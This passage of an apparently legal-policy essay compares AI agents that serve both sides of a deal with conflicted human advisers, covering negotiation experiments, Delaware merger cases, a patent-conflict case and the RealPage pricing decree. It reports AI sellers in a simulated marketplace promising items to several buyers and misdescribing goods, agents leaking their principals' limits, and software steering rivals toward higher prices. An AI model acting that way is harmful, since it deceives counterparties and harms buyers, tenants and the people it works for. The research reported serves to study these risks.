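Taraz and colleagues designed their scenario so that no option is honest, discreet and successful at once, and they don't claim that their rates apply elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of the replies they sampled, with similar rates before and after training. These rates probably depend a lot on how hard the other side presses for a reason.

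All the agents in a run shared one model, so the results also give a hint about whether copies of a model favor each other. In the 65 runs where both data scientists' agents wanted the same task, one gave way in only 11. Copies evidently don't always yield to each other, though there were no runs with mixed models for comparison.

### Cheating for a client

An AI agent's loyalty to one person doesn't protect the other people it deals with. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand marketplaces with 100 AI traders each. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied each market, put one of five models in charge of 20 of the traders, and ran the copy for another week. They did this with ordinary instructions, with added deadlines and sales targets, and with instructions to exploit other traders.

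Sellers running on each of the five models sometimes promised one item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. There were 71 such attempts, and deadlines raised the number to 107. The main measure was the share of sellers' agreed deals that the platform recorded as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. This share was 15.4% under ordinary instructions and 33.4% under instructions to exploit others. Under the latter, it reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4 but barely changed for GPT-5.5.

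Cheating raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had. Much of the increase depended on buyers not inspecting the items. When Wang and colleagues assumed that buyers who inspected an item would spot the problem and reject it, cheating raised average earnings from $17.65 to $18.18. The goods were simulated, and none of the buyers were human. The platform also let sellers accept several offers for the same item, which a real platform could prevent.

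When a provider serves both sides, one user's agent can harm another of the provider's users, a problem that a lawyer for one side doesn't have. If Ana's agent promises the bakery to both Ben and Cara, for example, one of them will lose out. Separating sessions may make this mistake more likely. If the agent deals with Ben in one session and Cara in another, and neither session has access to the other, each promise will look reasonable in the session where it is made.

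### What separate sessions secure

Separate sessions keep Ana's $400,000 minimum out of the text Ben's assistant sees, provided the sessions don't share memory. Project Deal suggests that separate sessions also let one provider's models bargain for opposing clients. But they don't ensure that both clients get equally good advice, and they can't stop Ana's own agent from telling Ben her minimum. In the used-car example and in Huang and colleagues' tests, agents leaked information through what they told the other side, and an agent has to tell the other side something in order to negotiate. Ana avoids this risk if she asks an assistant for a price in private and sends the offers herself.

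Ana's agent can reveal her limit through its offers alone. If it asks for $480,000, then $440,000, $420,000 and $410,000, Ben can guess that it will stop near $400,000. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes this kind of inference and adds random variation to the offers to make it harder. In 3,000 synthetic negotiations, the added variation cut the accuracy of the other side's guesses by 43% to 50%.

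One advantage of using the same app is that the operator can fix problems for both agents at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguish systems where one organization governs every agent from systems where agents belong to different organizations and none can control them all. They don't directly analyze consumers' agents dealing with each other, but the distinction applies. An operator that serves both Ana and Ben could randomize both agents' offers or give them equally strong models, while two rival companies would first have to agree to do so.

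### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows whether Ana is worse off because Ben's agent runs on the same model as hers. Researchers could start by changing only Ben's model, but a full test needs two models of similar strength from different providers, X and Y, in all four pairings: X selling to X, X to Y, Y to X and Y to Y. They would have to record both leaks and prices.

Price alone could miss favoritism, because if both agents made concessions to each other, the effects might cancel and leave the price unchanged. Leaks wouldn't cancel in the same way. Suppose sellers revealed their limit in 12% of X–X runs, 10% of Y–Y runs, and 8% of each kind of mixed run. The matched rates would add up to 22 points and the mixed rates to 16. A model that is careless, or good at extracting secrets, would raise both totals equally, so the extra six points would have to come from the match.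 Project Deal had four pairings of Opus and Haiku, but its price estimates treat the seller's model and the buyer's model as separate effects that add up, so they can't show an effect of matching.

Parts of this experiment have already been run. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares prices when models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba face themselves and each other. When GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the gains, so sharing a model evidently doesn't guarantee an even split. At that rate, Ben would get $18,950 of the $50,000 in the bakery sale and pay $431,050. The results varied a lot across providers, because Gemini's aggressive opening offers cancel out against another Gemini but work well against softer opponents. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models from the same series mostly closed more deals with each other.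 They may have compatible styles, or they may both bargain softly, and leak rates would help to tell which.

Li and Shi tested how often one small agent, which they had trained from Qwen, leaked information when only the counterparty's model changed. It leaked in 13 of 108 runs against Claude Sonnet, 14 against GPT-5 and 20 against Gemini 3 Flash. None of the counterparties was a Qwen model, so the comparison can't show whether an agent leaks more to a counterparty from its own model family.

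A leak doesn't always cost money. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that knew the other side's preferences formed an accurate picture of them but often failed to use it. The final price depended much more on the opening offer. An experiment that recorded only prices might therefore make a careless agent look safe, and a better negotiator could later exploit the same leak. Recording both leaks and prices is practical, since the negotiation game in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) already scores leaks and agreements together.

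The researchers should also vary whether the agents know which model they are facing. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that agents who could see each other's model family preferred to deal with their own, and that hiding the labels was an effective remedy. If the same happens in bargaining, an operator could easily protect Ana by never telling her agent which model Ben is using and by instructing Ben's agent not to mention it.

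## Merger advisers with interests on both sides: the Delaware cases

Unlike researchers, who can read everything their AI agents write, clients rarely see what their advisers say to the other side. Shareholders who sue over a merger sometimes see these exchanges, because a court can make a bank hand over internal emails. Several Delaware cases therefore show in unusual detail how an adviser behaves when it hopes to earn money from both the seller and the buyer.

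These cases end up in Delaware because many large American companies are incorporated there, and the state's law governs their directors' duties wherever the business operates. When directors sell control of a company, they must try to get the best value reasonably available for its shareholders. Judges require the directors' decisions to be reasonable, not perfect, but they examine a sale more closely than ordinary business decisions. Most directors have little experience of selling a company, so they rely on an investment bank to find buyers, value the business, and give a fairness opinion, a formal statement that the price is fair. The directors need to know about the bank's conflicts to supervise it, and the shareholders need to know about them before they vote on the deal.

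### Del Monte: the seller's bank wanted to lend to the buyer

Barclays advised Del Monte Foods on its $5.3 billion sale to a group led by the private equity firm KKR, and also wanted to lend KKR money for the purchase. An internal memo from January 2010 set out the bank's plan to seek part of the lending once Del Monte had signed with a buyer. A Barclays banker had already suggested Del Monte as a target to KKR, which paid the bank more than $66 million in fees over about two years. Del Monte's directors learned about this only after shareholders sued, as Vice Chancellor Laster (2011) recounted in *In re Del Monte Foods Company Shareholders Litigation*.

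A first round of bidding in early 2010 ended without a deal. KKR offered $17 a share, and a smaller firm called Vestar offered up to $17.50 but needed a partner. All the bidders had promised not to team up without Del Monte's written permission. That September, when Barclays had no authority to act for Del Monte, it paired Vestar with KKR anyway. KKR then made an offer without mentioning Vestar, and Barclays helped to hide the partnership. The board didn't know that Barclays had already paired the two firms. It decided to negotiate only with KKR, partly because it thought no other bidders were waiting and that Vestar, the highest bidder from the first round, couldn't bid without a larger partner.

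In November, with the price still unsettled, Barclays asked KKR for a third of the lending. Barclays asked Del Monte for permission only after KKR had agreed, and Del Monte consented without getting anything in return. Barclays expected to earn $21 million to $24 million from the loan, about as much as the $23.5 million it would earn for advising Del Monte. The formal consent letter included a warning that Barclays would protect its own interests as a lender. But the directors didn't know that Barclays had planned from the start to help finance the buyer, or that it had brought Vestar and KKR together.

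The final price was $19 a share. Barclays then spent 45 days looking for a better offer, although it would have lost half its fees if a rival buyer who didn't need its loan had won. Laster calculated that such a buyer would have had to pay between $24.25 and $26 a share for Barclays to earn as much as it would from the $19 deal. The bank contacted 53 parties and none of them bid, perhaps because $19 was already a good price. Nobody could be sure, because Barclays had so little reason to find a higher bid.

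Laster delayed the shareholders' vote for 20 days and suspended the contract terms that made a rival bid harder. His findings were preliminary, since there had been no trial. He thought the shareholders would probably show that the directors had acted unreasonably and that KKR had knowingly helped. A Federalist Society commentary highlights the puzzle of how directors who knew nothing of their adviser's wrongdoing could be in breach themselves. Laster reasoned that it was their job to supervise the bank, and they had approved both the loan and Vestar's involvement without giving either much thought. He thought the directors were very unlikely to have to pay damages.

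*Del Monte Settlement Highlights Risk of Conflicts in Buyout Financing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) reports a proposed settlement of $89.4 million, funded by Del Monte's new owners and Barclays. According to Petfood Industry, this gave shareholders about 50 cents a share on top of the $19 buyout price.

### El Paso: a known conflict, a barrier and a second bank

Barclays hid its conflict, but in the next case El Paso's directors knew about Goldman Sachs's main conflict. Goldman was advising El Paso, an energy company, while owning 19% of Kinder Morgan, the company that wanted to buy El Paso. The stake was worth about $4 billion, and Goldman controlled two seats on Kinder Morgan's board. However, Goldman's lead banker, Steve Daniel, didn't disclose that he personally owned about $340,000 of Kinder Morgan stock, as Chancellor Strine (2012) found in *In re El Paso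 Corporation Shareholder Litigation*.

Goldman set up an information barrier between the bankers advising El Paso and the people managing the stake. El Paso also hired Morgan Stanley as a second adviser. Strine thought neither measure had worked.

Goldman's advisers knew that their firm would gain if Kinder Morgan bought El Paso cheaply, even if a barrier stopped them from exchanging files with other Goldman bankers. El Paso's managers came to suspect that other parts of Goldman were pressing the advisers to negotiate less hard with Kinder Morgan, and excluded the advisers from discussions of tactics. Yet Goldman kept advising on the main alternative to the sale, spinning off El Paso's oil and gas exploration business as a separate company. Between May and October 2011, Goldman lowered its estimate of that business's value from $8–10 billion to $6–8 billion, which made Kinder Morgan's offer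 look better by comparison. The market value of similar companies had also fallen, but the board had no easy way to tell whether the lower estimate reflected that fall or Goldman's interest in the sale.

El Paso brought in a second bank, Morgan Stanley, to correct for a bias toward the merger. But Goldman had an exclusive contract to advise on the spin-off, worth $25 million if it went ahead, and refused to give up the exclusivity. Morgan Stanley would therefore get $35 million if El Paso sold to Kinder Morgan and nothing if El Paso chose the spin-off, which gave the bank its own reason to favor the merger. Del Monte's second bank, Perella Weinberg, had a better arrangement, since its fee didn't depend on the sale closing, but it arrived near the end and didn't take over the negotiations from Barclays.

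El Paso's chief executive, Doug Foshee, had a separate conflict. He negotiated the price alone while privately considering a bid to buy the exploration business from Kinder Morgan afterwards. Kinder Morgan agreed in principle to pay $27.55 a share, then backed out, and the two companies settled on a package worth $26.87. The drop was worth about $534 million in total. As the owner of 19% of the buyer, Goldman stood to gain very roughly $100 million from it, compared with the $20 million it asked for advising El Paso on the merger. (The real figure would depend on how Kinder Morgan's own shares, which made up part of the price, responded.)

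When lawyers asked Foshee about Daniel's shares, he said they might matter to him as a possible conflict within "one person's brain" rather than between two divisions. The barrier a bank can put between its divisions can't separate a banker from his own investments.

Strine concluded that the shareholders would probably prove that disloyalty had tainted the merger. He let the vote go ahead anyway because no other buyer had appeared, the offer was 47.8% above El Paso's share price a month before Kinder Morgan's first bid, and the shareholders could vote it down themselves. He also doubted that they could hold Goldman liable, because El Paso had known about Goldman's largest conflict and had tried to deal with it. Disclosure therefore gave Goldman a good deal of legal protection without making its advice more reliable.

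### Rural/Metro: the bank that had to pay

In 2011 RBC Capital Markets advised Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, on its sale to the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. EMS, which owned Rural/Metro's main competitor, was for sale at the same time. RBC told Rural/Metro's directors that it hoped to lend to whoever bought their company. It didn't tell them that it planned to use its role as their adviser to win lending work from the bidders for EMS, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision on RBC's appeal, *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (Valihura, 2015).

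RBC hoped to earn up to $60.1 million from the two deals, including as much as $55 million from lending. It had much less to gain in advisory fees by pushing for a high price. Rural/Metro would pay a 3% fee on the part of the price above $16 a share, and RBC would get 60% of that fee, or 1.8 cents for every extra dollar the shareholders received. To earn $55 million that way, RBC would have had to raise the price by about $3 billion, roughly five times the $590 million it was offering to lend the buyer.

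To suit its lending plan, RBC scheduled the Rural/Metro auction to run alongside the sale of EMS, which discouraged bidders who were busy with EMS. Some told Rural/Metro's advisers that they would prefer the sales to be staggered. J.P. Morgan separately advised Rural/Metro's chief executive to carry on with his growth plan for another year. Warburg had dropped out of the EMS auction and was free to concentrate on Rural/Metro. One of its partners privately described the competition as a "motley group."

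On Saturday, March 26, 2011, Rural/Metro's board had an offer of $17.25 a share from Warburg that didn't include any lending from RBC. RBC's senior bankers spent part of the day trying to persuade Warburg to borrow from RBC, and offered to fund a $65 million credit line for another company that Warburg owned. Meanwhile, their colleagues were revising the valuation. That morning, a comparison with earlier sales of similar companies, using Wall Street's estimate of Rural/Metro's earnings, had valued the company at $13.31 to $19.15 a share. By the afternoon the range was $8.19 to $16.71, which made Warburg's offer look generous. The full board received its first valuation of the sale process late on Sunday evening and approved the deal after midnight. The hope of a fee was enough to distort RBC's advice, since Warburg never borrowed from it.

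RBC's contract said that RBC "may" lend to companies buying Rural/Metro or similar businesses, but the trial court held that this general warning didn't excuse RBC from telling the board about specific conflicts. Shareholders got even less information. The proxy statement, which a company sends its shareholders before a vote, mentioned that RBC was willing to lend to buyers but left out the plan for EMS and the last-minute approach to Warburg. It also described RBC's calculations incorrectly.

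The shareholders' claim against RBC was for aiding and abetting, meaning that it had helped someone else to breach a duty. In *Del Monte*, Laster listed what such a claim requires:

- a fiduciary relationship, such as the one between directors and shareholders
- a breach of the fiduciary's duty
- knowing participation in that breach by the defendant
- damage caused by the breach.

Rural/Metro's directors had breached their duty of care by failing to supervise the sale and RBC. RBC could be liable for aiding that breach even if the directors meant no harm, but only if RBC had participated knowingly. The court found that the evidence supported a finding of knowing participation, and Skadden's *Insights* (2016) notes how much the court stressed the need to prove the adviser's state of mind. Richards, Layton & Finger's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2016) also identifies knowing participation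 as the basis for RBC's liability. According to Shearman & Sterling (2015), this was the first time Delaware's highest court had held a financial adviser liable to shareholders for aiding a breach of the duty of care.

The trial court put the shareholders' loss at $91.3 million, the difference between what they received and what Rural/Metro was worth as a continuing business. RBC had to pay 83% of that, or $75.8 million, plus interest. Its codefendants had agreed to settle before the trial, the directors for $6.6 million and the second bank, Moelis, for $5 million. But the Supreme Court rejected the suggestion that banks are gatekeepers, as the full title of Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Rural/Metro Affirms $76 Million Judgment* indicates, and did not make them generally responsible for policing boards.

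### Uninformed votes and the recent changes

A deal can also lose its protection from lawsuits when conflicts are hidden. When a controlling shareholder wanted to buy out the other shareholders, Delaware courts would defer to the deal if a committee of independent directors and a fully informed majority of those shareholders both approved it. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court twice refused to defer because the shareholders hadn't heard enough about the committee's advisers.

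In *City of Dearborn v. Brookfield*, the committee's bank, Morgan Stanley, had about $470 million invested in the buyer's group, and the proxy statement didn't mention it. The trial judge thought the investment was too small a part of Morgan Stanley's holdings to matter, but the Supreme Court considered what a shareholder would want to know and found $470 million large enough to matter. In *City of Sarasota v. Inovalon*, an adviser might work for members of the buying group, according to the proxy statement, when it was already doing some of that work. The proxy statement also left out nearly $400 million in fees that J.P. Morgan had earned from members of the group. Both decisions revived lawsuits that the trial court had dismissed, so neither established that the advice was bad or the price too low.

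In March 2025 Delaware made some conflicted deals easier to defend by amending section 144 of its corporation law. The section now protects transactions involving conflicted directors or controlling shareholders if the transactions get specified approvals. When a controlling shareholder buys out the other shareholders, that protection still requires both a committee's approval and an informed shareholder vote. Undisclosed adviser conflicts should therefore still matter in a case like *Brookfield*, though the courts have had little time to decide how much.

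The Delaware Supreme Court has also made aiding-and-abetting claims against buyers harder to win. In *Mindbody* (2024) and *Columbia Pipeline* (2025), it overturned judgments against buyers, and now requires proof that a buyer actually knew about the directors' breach and that its own part in it was wrong. These rulings don't overturn the ruling against RBC, which was the seller's own adviser and had created much of the problem. But they would make it harder to bring the kind of claim that Laster thought would probably succeed against KKR.

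### What a provider paid by both sides would have to disclose

Suppose the operator of the bakery app charges Ana 1% of the sale price and also earns $8,000 from a lender if Ben borrows through the app, while Cara would pay cash. If Ben buys the bakery for $425,000, the operator makes $4,250 from Ana and $8,000 from the lender, a total of $12,250. Cara would have to pay $1,225,000 for the operator to make as much from a sale to her. Even if Ana's and Ben's sessions were completely separate, the operator would still have a reason to steer Ana toward Ben.

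Under the reasoning in these cases, the operator would have to tell Ana, before she relied on the app to choose between Ben and Cara, that it would get $8,000 if, and only if, Ben borrowed to buy the bakery. A sentence in the terms of service saying that it "may receive fees from lenders" would not be enough, because it would be too much like RBC's contract. If the operator started discussing a loan with Ben halfway through the sale, it would have to tell Ana then as well. A lawyer in the operator's position would need informed consent from the start.

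Telling Ana wouldn't improve the advice, as *El Paso* shows, but it would let her get a second opinion. She should check how the second adviser gets paid. An app that earns a commission only if she sells to Ben would be as little help to her as Morgan Stanley, the second adviser, was to El Paso. If she owned the bakery with her brother, he would also need to know about the $8,000 before agreeing to the sale.

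Suppose instead that Ana and Ben each pay $20 a month for a general assistant. The provider gets $40 a month whether or not the bakery sells, and whatever the price. None of the banks had an arrangement like this, and the judges were mostly suspicious of money that depended on a particular outcome. The provider wants both customers to keep subscribing, but it has little reason to care which of them does better out of the sale, and it usually doesn't know that they're dealing with each other. It would be sensible for the provider to tell them that it serves both sides of many deals, but it would be hard to justify treating a $20 monthly fee like a $4 billion stake.

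A flat fee is less reassuring when one customer is much bigger than the other. If Ben were a private equity firm paying the provider $5 million a year, the provider would have a strong reason to keep him happy, much as Barclays did with KKR. The same would be true if the provider owned part of Ben's company. Under the reasoning in *Brookfield* and *Inovalon*, the provider would have to disclose the size of the fees or the stake, and it couldn't avoid doing so by arguing that they were a small part of its total business.

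The analogy is weakest on liability. RBC was liable because it knowingly helped directors breach their duty to shareholders. If Ana owns the whole bakery, she owes no such duty to anyone, so there's no breach for the operator to aid. She would need a claim against the operator itself, based on a promise of loyalty that the consumer terms Greenwood surveyed don't expressly make. The shareholders of a company whose board relied on an AI adviser could try the same kind of claim as Rural/Metro's shareholders, but they would have to show that the provider knew what was happening. That might be possible if an employee had written instructions favoring the buyer, but it would be much harder if the model had learned in training to recommend selling early.

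## Serving business competitors

Suppose Ben buys the bakery, and Cara, who lost out, opens another one across the street and competes for the same customers. If Ben asked Dana to renegotiate his lease and Cara asked her to sue a flour supplier, good work for either client could cost the other money. Dana could still act for both, and she normally wouldn't need their consent.

Comment 6 to Rule 1.7 allows this. Under the Massachusetts version, acting in unrelated matters for clients whose interests are "only economically adverse" doesn't ordinarily create a conflict. The ABA's ethics committee explained in 2004 that direct adversity requires a clash between the clients' legal rights and duties. Cara may use the money from her lawsuit to undercut Ben, but he has no legal right to keep his customers. If Ben asked Dana whether Cara's sign infringed his trademark, Dana would have a conflict,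 because she would be advising one client about his legal rights against another.

A stricter rule would make it hard to find a specialist, since a lawyer who knew the bakery trade could take only one bakery as a client. But the comment covers only unrelated matters, and it applies to those only "ordinarily." It's less clear what should happen when two rivals ask the same firm for nearly the same thing.

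### Two patents for screwless eyeglasses

In 2003 an inventor named Chris Maling hired the law firm Finnegan to patent his designs for screwless eyeglasses. Lawyers in its Boston office worked for him until 2009 and obtained four patents. During those years, lawyers in its Washington office sought patents on similar eyeglasses for Masunaga, a Japanese competitor. The firm told neither client about the other.

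Maling sued when he found out. He had paid Finnegan more than $100,000, and said he had put millions into a product he wouldn't have developed if he had known. He alleged that the firm took 14 months to prepare his application and worked faster for Masunaga. In 2008 the firm also declined to write a legal opinion on how similar the two sets of patents were, and he said he lost his funding as a result.

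A judge dismissed *Chris E. Maling vs. Finnegan, Henderson, Farabow, Garrett & Dunner, LLP* before either side presented evidence, and the state's highest court upheld the dismissal. Writing for the court, Cordy (2015) assumed that Maling's allegations were true and asked whether they amounted to a conflict.

Maling and Masunaga weren't directly adverse, because they wanted different patents for similar devices, and both got them. Cordy compared this with a 1988 case about a firm that applied for radio licenses for several clients. A conflict could have developed if two clients' stations interfered with each other's signals, but nobody had claimed that they would. Similarly, under patent law at the time, if two applications claimed the same invention or an obvious variant of it, the patent office could hold an "interference proceeding" to decide who had invented it first. Only one applicant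 could win, so a firm representing both would have needed their consent to continue.

Maling also argued that Finnegan had held back in its work for him to protect Masunaga, which would be a material limitation. Cordy wanted specifics, like those in an earlier case, *Sentinel*, where a firm filed a patent application for a company and, two weeks later, one for the company's former employee. The firm's own lawyers couldn't find a patentable difference between the two. The patent office granted the former employee's patent first and rejected the company's application because of it. The firm then narrowed the company's claims.

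The result for Maling could have been different if he had adequately alleged that:

- the patent office had started an interference proceeding, or a reasonable patent lawyer would have expected one
- Finnegan had narrowed or delayed his applications for Masunaga's benefit
- it had revealed his confidences or used them to help Masunaga
- it had agreed to give him opinions on infringement, or should have foreseen that he would need one.

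Cordy thought a conflict probably arose when Maling asked for the opinion in 2008, but that the firm responded properly by declining to write it. The distance between the Boston and Washington offices made little difference, because a conflict in one office is imputed to the others. Solomont and Palmer (2016), in *Maling v. Finnegan, Henderson, Farabow, Garrett & Dunner, LLP*, emphasize that the court held only that representing competitors is not automatically a violation. Still, a client like Maling would struggle to allege most of the facts on this list, because the evidence would usually be in a competitor's confidential file.

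Similar wording in two clients' documents would be much weaker evidence of a leak if their adviser were an AI. Cordy mentions a California case in which a law firm allegedly used nearly identical language in patent applications for two competitors, and the court could infer that the firm had improperly disclosed client information. But two sessions of one model can produce similar text simply because they share weights. If Ben and Cara found the same paragraph in both their business plans, they would need the session records to tell whether anything had leaked.

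### What the government alleged against RealPage

Maling complained that his adviser had helped a rival. RealPage's clients had much less reason to complain, because their tenants were the ones who allegedly lost money.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. The federal government and a group of states sued it in 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarizes the allegations. Landlords gave RealPage private data about signed leases, renewals and expected vacancies, which RealPage used both to train its models and to recommend rents to their competitors. According to the complaint, the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information and to align how they set prices. The government also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market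 for the software.

Some of the alleged alignment came from rules in the software. It calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data, and its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. Landlords could reject a recommendation. But according to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors strong enforcement, the complaint alleges that RealPage made rejection slow and encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically.

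Consent works differently in antitrust law than in conflict-of-interest law. If Finnegan had told Maling and Masunaga about each other and both had agreed to proceed, Maling would have had little to sue about. But it would help prove the government's case against RealPage if every landlord in a city knowingly agreed to let the company use its data to set competitors' rents. The tenants who have to pay the higher rents are not asked for their consent.

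### A barrier for a model

In November 2025, the government and RealPage proposed a settlement in the form of a consent decree, which is a court order that both sides accept. The court has since entered the judgment, according to a July filing in the same case by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Reports in May 2026 had differed on whether the approval was final. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) has "final" in the headline but "preliminary" in the summary. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported that the judge had signed off, and WSOC-TV described the result as a final judgment.

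The Justice Department's deal with RealPage doesn't end the litigation. States have told the court that the deal doesn't resolve their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In October 2026 a different judge approved about $360 million in settlements between renters and 41 property companies, which deny wrongdoing. RealPage wasn't part of those settlements, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*.

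A law firm's information barrier separates people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) instead separates two stages in the life of a model. In training, RealPage builds or adjusts a model by analyzing data. At runtime, the software applies the model to a particular building and recommends a rent. The proposed decree has different rules for each stage:

| Stage | Can RealPage use competitors' nonpublic data? | Main exceptions and further limits |
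|---|---|---|
| Training | Only if it is at least 12 months old and not from an active lease | Rent figures can train only one of the three current models, and no model can pick out an area smaller than a state |
| Runtime | Generally no | A building with too little history can borrow data from another metropolitan area; some surveys from before October 2024 remain usable |

The 12-month limit makes the data too old to reveal what a competitor is charging now. The separate ban on active leases covers longer contracts. If a tenant signed a two-year lease 14 months ago, the record is old enough, but RealPage can't use it because the lease is still active and its rent is current. RealPage can treat all leases in a copy of the database that is at least 16 months old as inactive, even if a few are still running. The department reasoned that the 16-month minimum would exclude virtually all active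 leases, because only about 7% of leases last longer than a year.

The decree also requires landlords to set their own limits for automatic acceptance, bars RealPage from rewarding them for accepting recommendations, and requires the software to let prices fall below the floor as easily as they rise above the ceiling.

RealPage must pay for a monitor to check its compliance for three years, and the government can add up to 18 months. The monitor can inspect the code, interview employees, and get documents showing how RealPage trains its models and whether it uses nonpublic data. The government therefore gets reports based on the monitor's inspection, unlike a client who has to trust a firm's description of its own barrier. The decree lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

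### One rent, before and after

Suppose a landlord has an empty two-bedroom apartment, and the software estimates from the building's own records that it would rent for $1,850 a month. Nearby competitors' private records show rents between $1,900 and $2,200.

Under the system the government described, the software could turn those private records into a floor of $1,900 and a ceiling of $2,200. It would then recommend $1,900, although $1,850 would fill the apartment. If stronger demand had raised the estimate to $2,260, the software could have recommended that amount, even though it was above the ceiling. The landlord never sees a competitor's lease but still benefits from knowing, in effect, that nobody nearby is charging less than $1,900.

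Under the decree, the software can't use those private records to price the apartment. It can still use the landlord's own records and the rents that competitors advertise. Suppose the advertised rents give the same range, and the landlord allows recommendations up to 5% past either end. The lowest possible recommendation is now $1,805, so the software can recommend $1,850. A tenant who takes the apartment at that rent pays $600 less over a year.

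Competitors' data can still affect the $1,850 estimate. The estimate depends partly on predictions of whether people will apply for an apartment or renew a lease, and RealPage can train the models behind those predictions on other landlords' old records.

### Whether the barrier is strong enough

The American Antitrust Institute objects that this still lets RealPage pool its clients' private data in training. RealPage can combine year-old records with fresh local data from public sources such as Zillow, and the resulting models may still push rents up. The department replies that old data raises minimal concerns, and that a state is bigger than any of the local rental markets in the complaint. A model could learn how often tenants in North Carolina accept a 6% increase without learning what the building next door charges.

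I'd accept that reply for secrets, but it's weaker on strategy. Last month's rent goes out of date, but the lesson that tenants will put up with 6% may hold for years, and every landlord who uses the software benefits from it. The department itself wrote that firms shouldn't set prices using "insight drawn from their competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data," and that lesson sounds like that kind of insight. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) took a harder line with Willow Bridge, one of the property companies in the same lawsuit. The decree it proposed in July would bar Willow Bridge from using other companies' nonpublic data in any pricing software of its own, even for training.

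The institute also argues that landlords can coordinate without shared data. Suppose RealPage recommended an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord could reject it and still feel safe raising rents by 10%, knowing that competitors had probably received the same advice. The decree makes recommendations easier to reject, but this coordination can happen even if every landlord rejects them.

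Two of the institute's other objections are about drafting. The first is that a landlord can still find out a competitor's private figures and type them into the software to get a recommendation. This gap looks real at runtime. The institute says RealPage can train on such figures too, but the proposed decree seems to forbid that. The institute also worries that a "Subject Property" might mean any building that uses the software, which would let RealPage go on using all its clients' data at runtime. That reading is hard to reconcile with the department's explanation that recommendations must rely on the owner's own nonpublic data or on public data. The decree also tells the court to interpret it in light of its purpose, even where the wording is unclear.

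The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026) defended the settlement after eight comments. The judge approved it, but a court reviewing such a settlement decides only whether it falls within the range that serves the public interest, so the approval doesn't show that the critics were wrong. If the settlement doesn't fix the problem, the government has five years to ask for more.

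### State laws on shared pricing software

The decree binds only RealPage, but some states have passed laws that apply to everyone. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm," meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to do so while coercing another business into adopting the recommended price. The definition covers public data as well as private, so if Ben and Cara each ask an assistant to look up the other's menu and suggest prices, the assistant may well count as a common pricing algorithm. Nobody would break this law, though, without an agreement or coercion.

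New York's 2025 law covers only residential rents but goes further. It targets software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms. Training an algorithm on the data counts as processing it, and the law has no exemption for old data. Software that satisfied the RealPage decree could therefore still be illegal in New York. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025.

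### When a general assistant becomes like RealPage

Ben and Cara compete, but they can use the same assistant to write job ads, read leases and plan menus. The situation will look like *Maling* because nothing passes between their sessions. It would start to look like RealPage if the service either pooled their nonpublic data or steered them toward the same pricing strategy.

An ordinary chatbot with separate sessions doesn't pool data at runtime. A bakery app might, if it connected to every shop's cash register and used all the sales records to advise each owner. Training on customers' conversations also pools their data, and the 12-month rule would be a poor fit for a general assistant. Ben's prices will be out of date in a year, but his sourdough recipe and his plan to open a second shop in two years won't be.

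Steering is harder to spot, because the advice can be good for both of them. Suppose Ben and Cara each sell 200 croissants a day at $4, and each croissant costs $2 to make. These are Ben's daily profits if he raises his price to $4.40:

| What Cara does | Croissants Ben sells | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of them raises the price | 200 | $400 |
| Cara stays at $4 | 150 | $360 |
| Cara also charges $4.40 | 190 | $456 |

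An adviser that knew only Ben's business would tell him to keep his price at $4 unless it had some reason to expect Cara to raise hers too. An app that advised both could recommend $4.40 to both without telling either anything about the other. Each would make $56 more a day, and their customers would pay 10% more for breakfast. Neither client would have grounds to complain of disloyalty.

The two owners are much less likely to end up at $4.40 if neither knows what advice the other is getting. Landlords allegedly understood that their competitors were using RealPage in the same way, but Ben usually doesn't know whether Cara consults the same assistant, let alone asks it about croissants. He would have much better reason to expect her to follow if every bakery in town had bought the same app for setting prices.

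A provider could test its assistant for this by giving it Ben's costs and sales and asking for a price, then repeating the question and adding only that Cara uses the same assistant. If the recommended price rose from $4 to $4.40, the model would be relying on its advice to Cara to make the higher price profitable for Ben.

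## Arguing opposite sides of the same question

Dana has a positional conflict if she argues for one client a legal position that harms another client in an unrelated case. Suppose a baker quits Ben's shop, and Ben sues to enforce her noncompete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for a year. Cara signed a similar agreement at her last job, and her former employer is suing her over it. Ben needs the state's courts to uphold these agreements, and Cara needs them to refuse. If Dana writes both briefs, her argument for one client could hurt the other's case.

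Under Comment 24 to Rule 1.7, a lawyer may ordinarily take inconsistent positions in different courts at different times, as the law firm Stinson (2026) explains in an ethics column. A conflict arises only if arguing for Ben materially limits the lawyer's work for Cara, not merely because a win for Ben might set a precedent that is bad for Cara.

### When opposite arguments become a conflict

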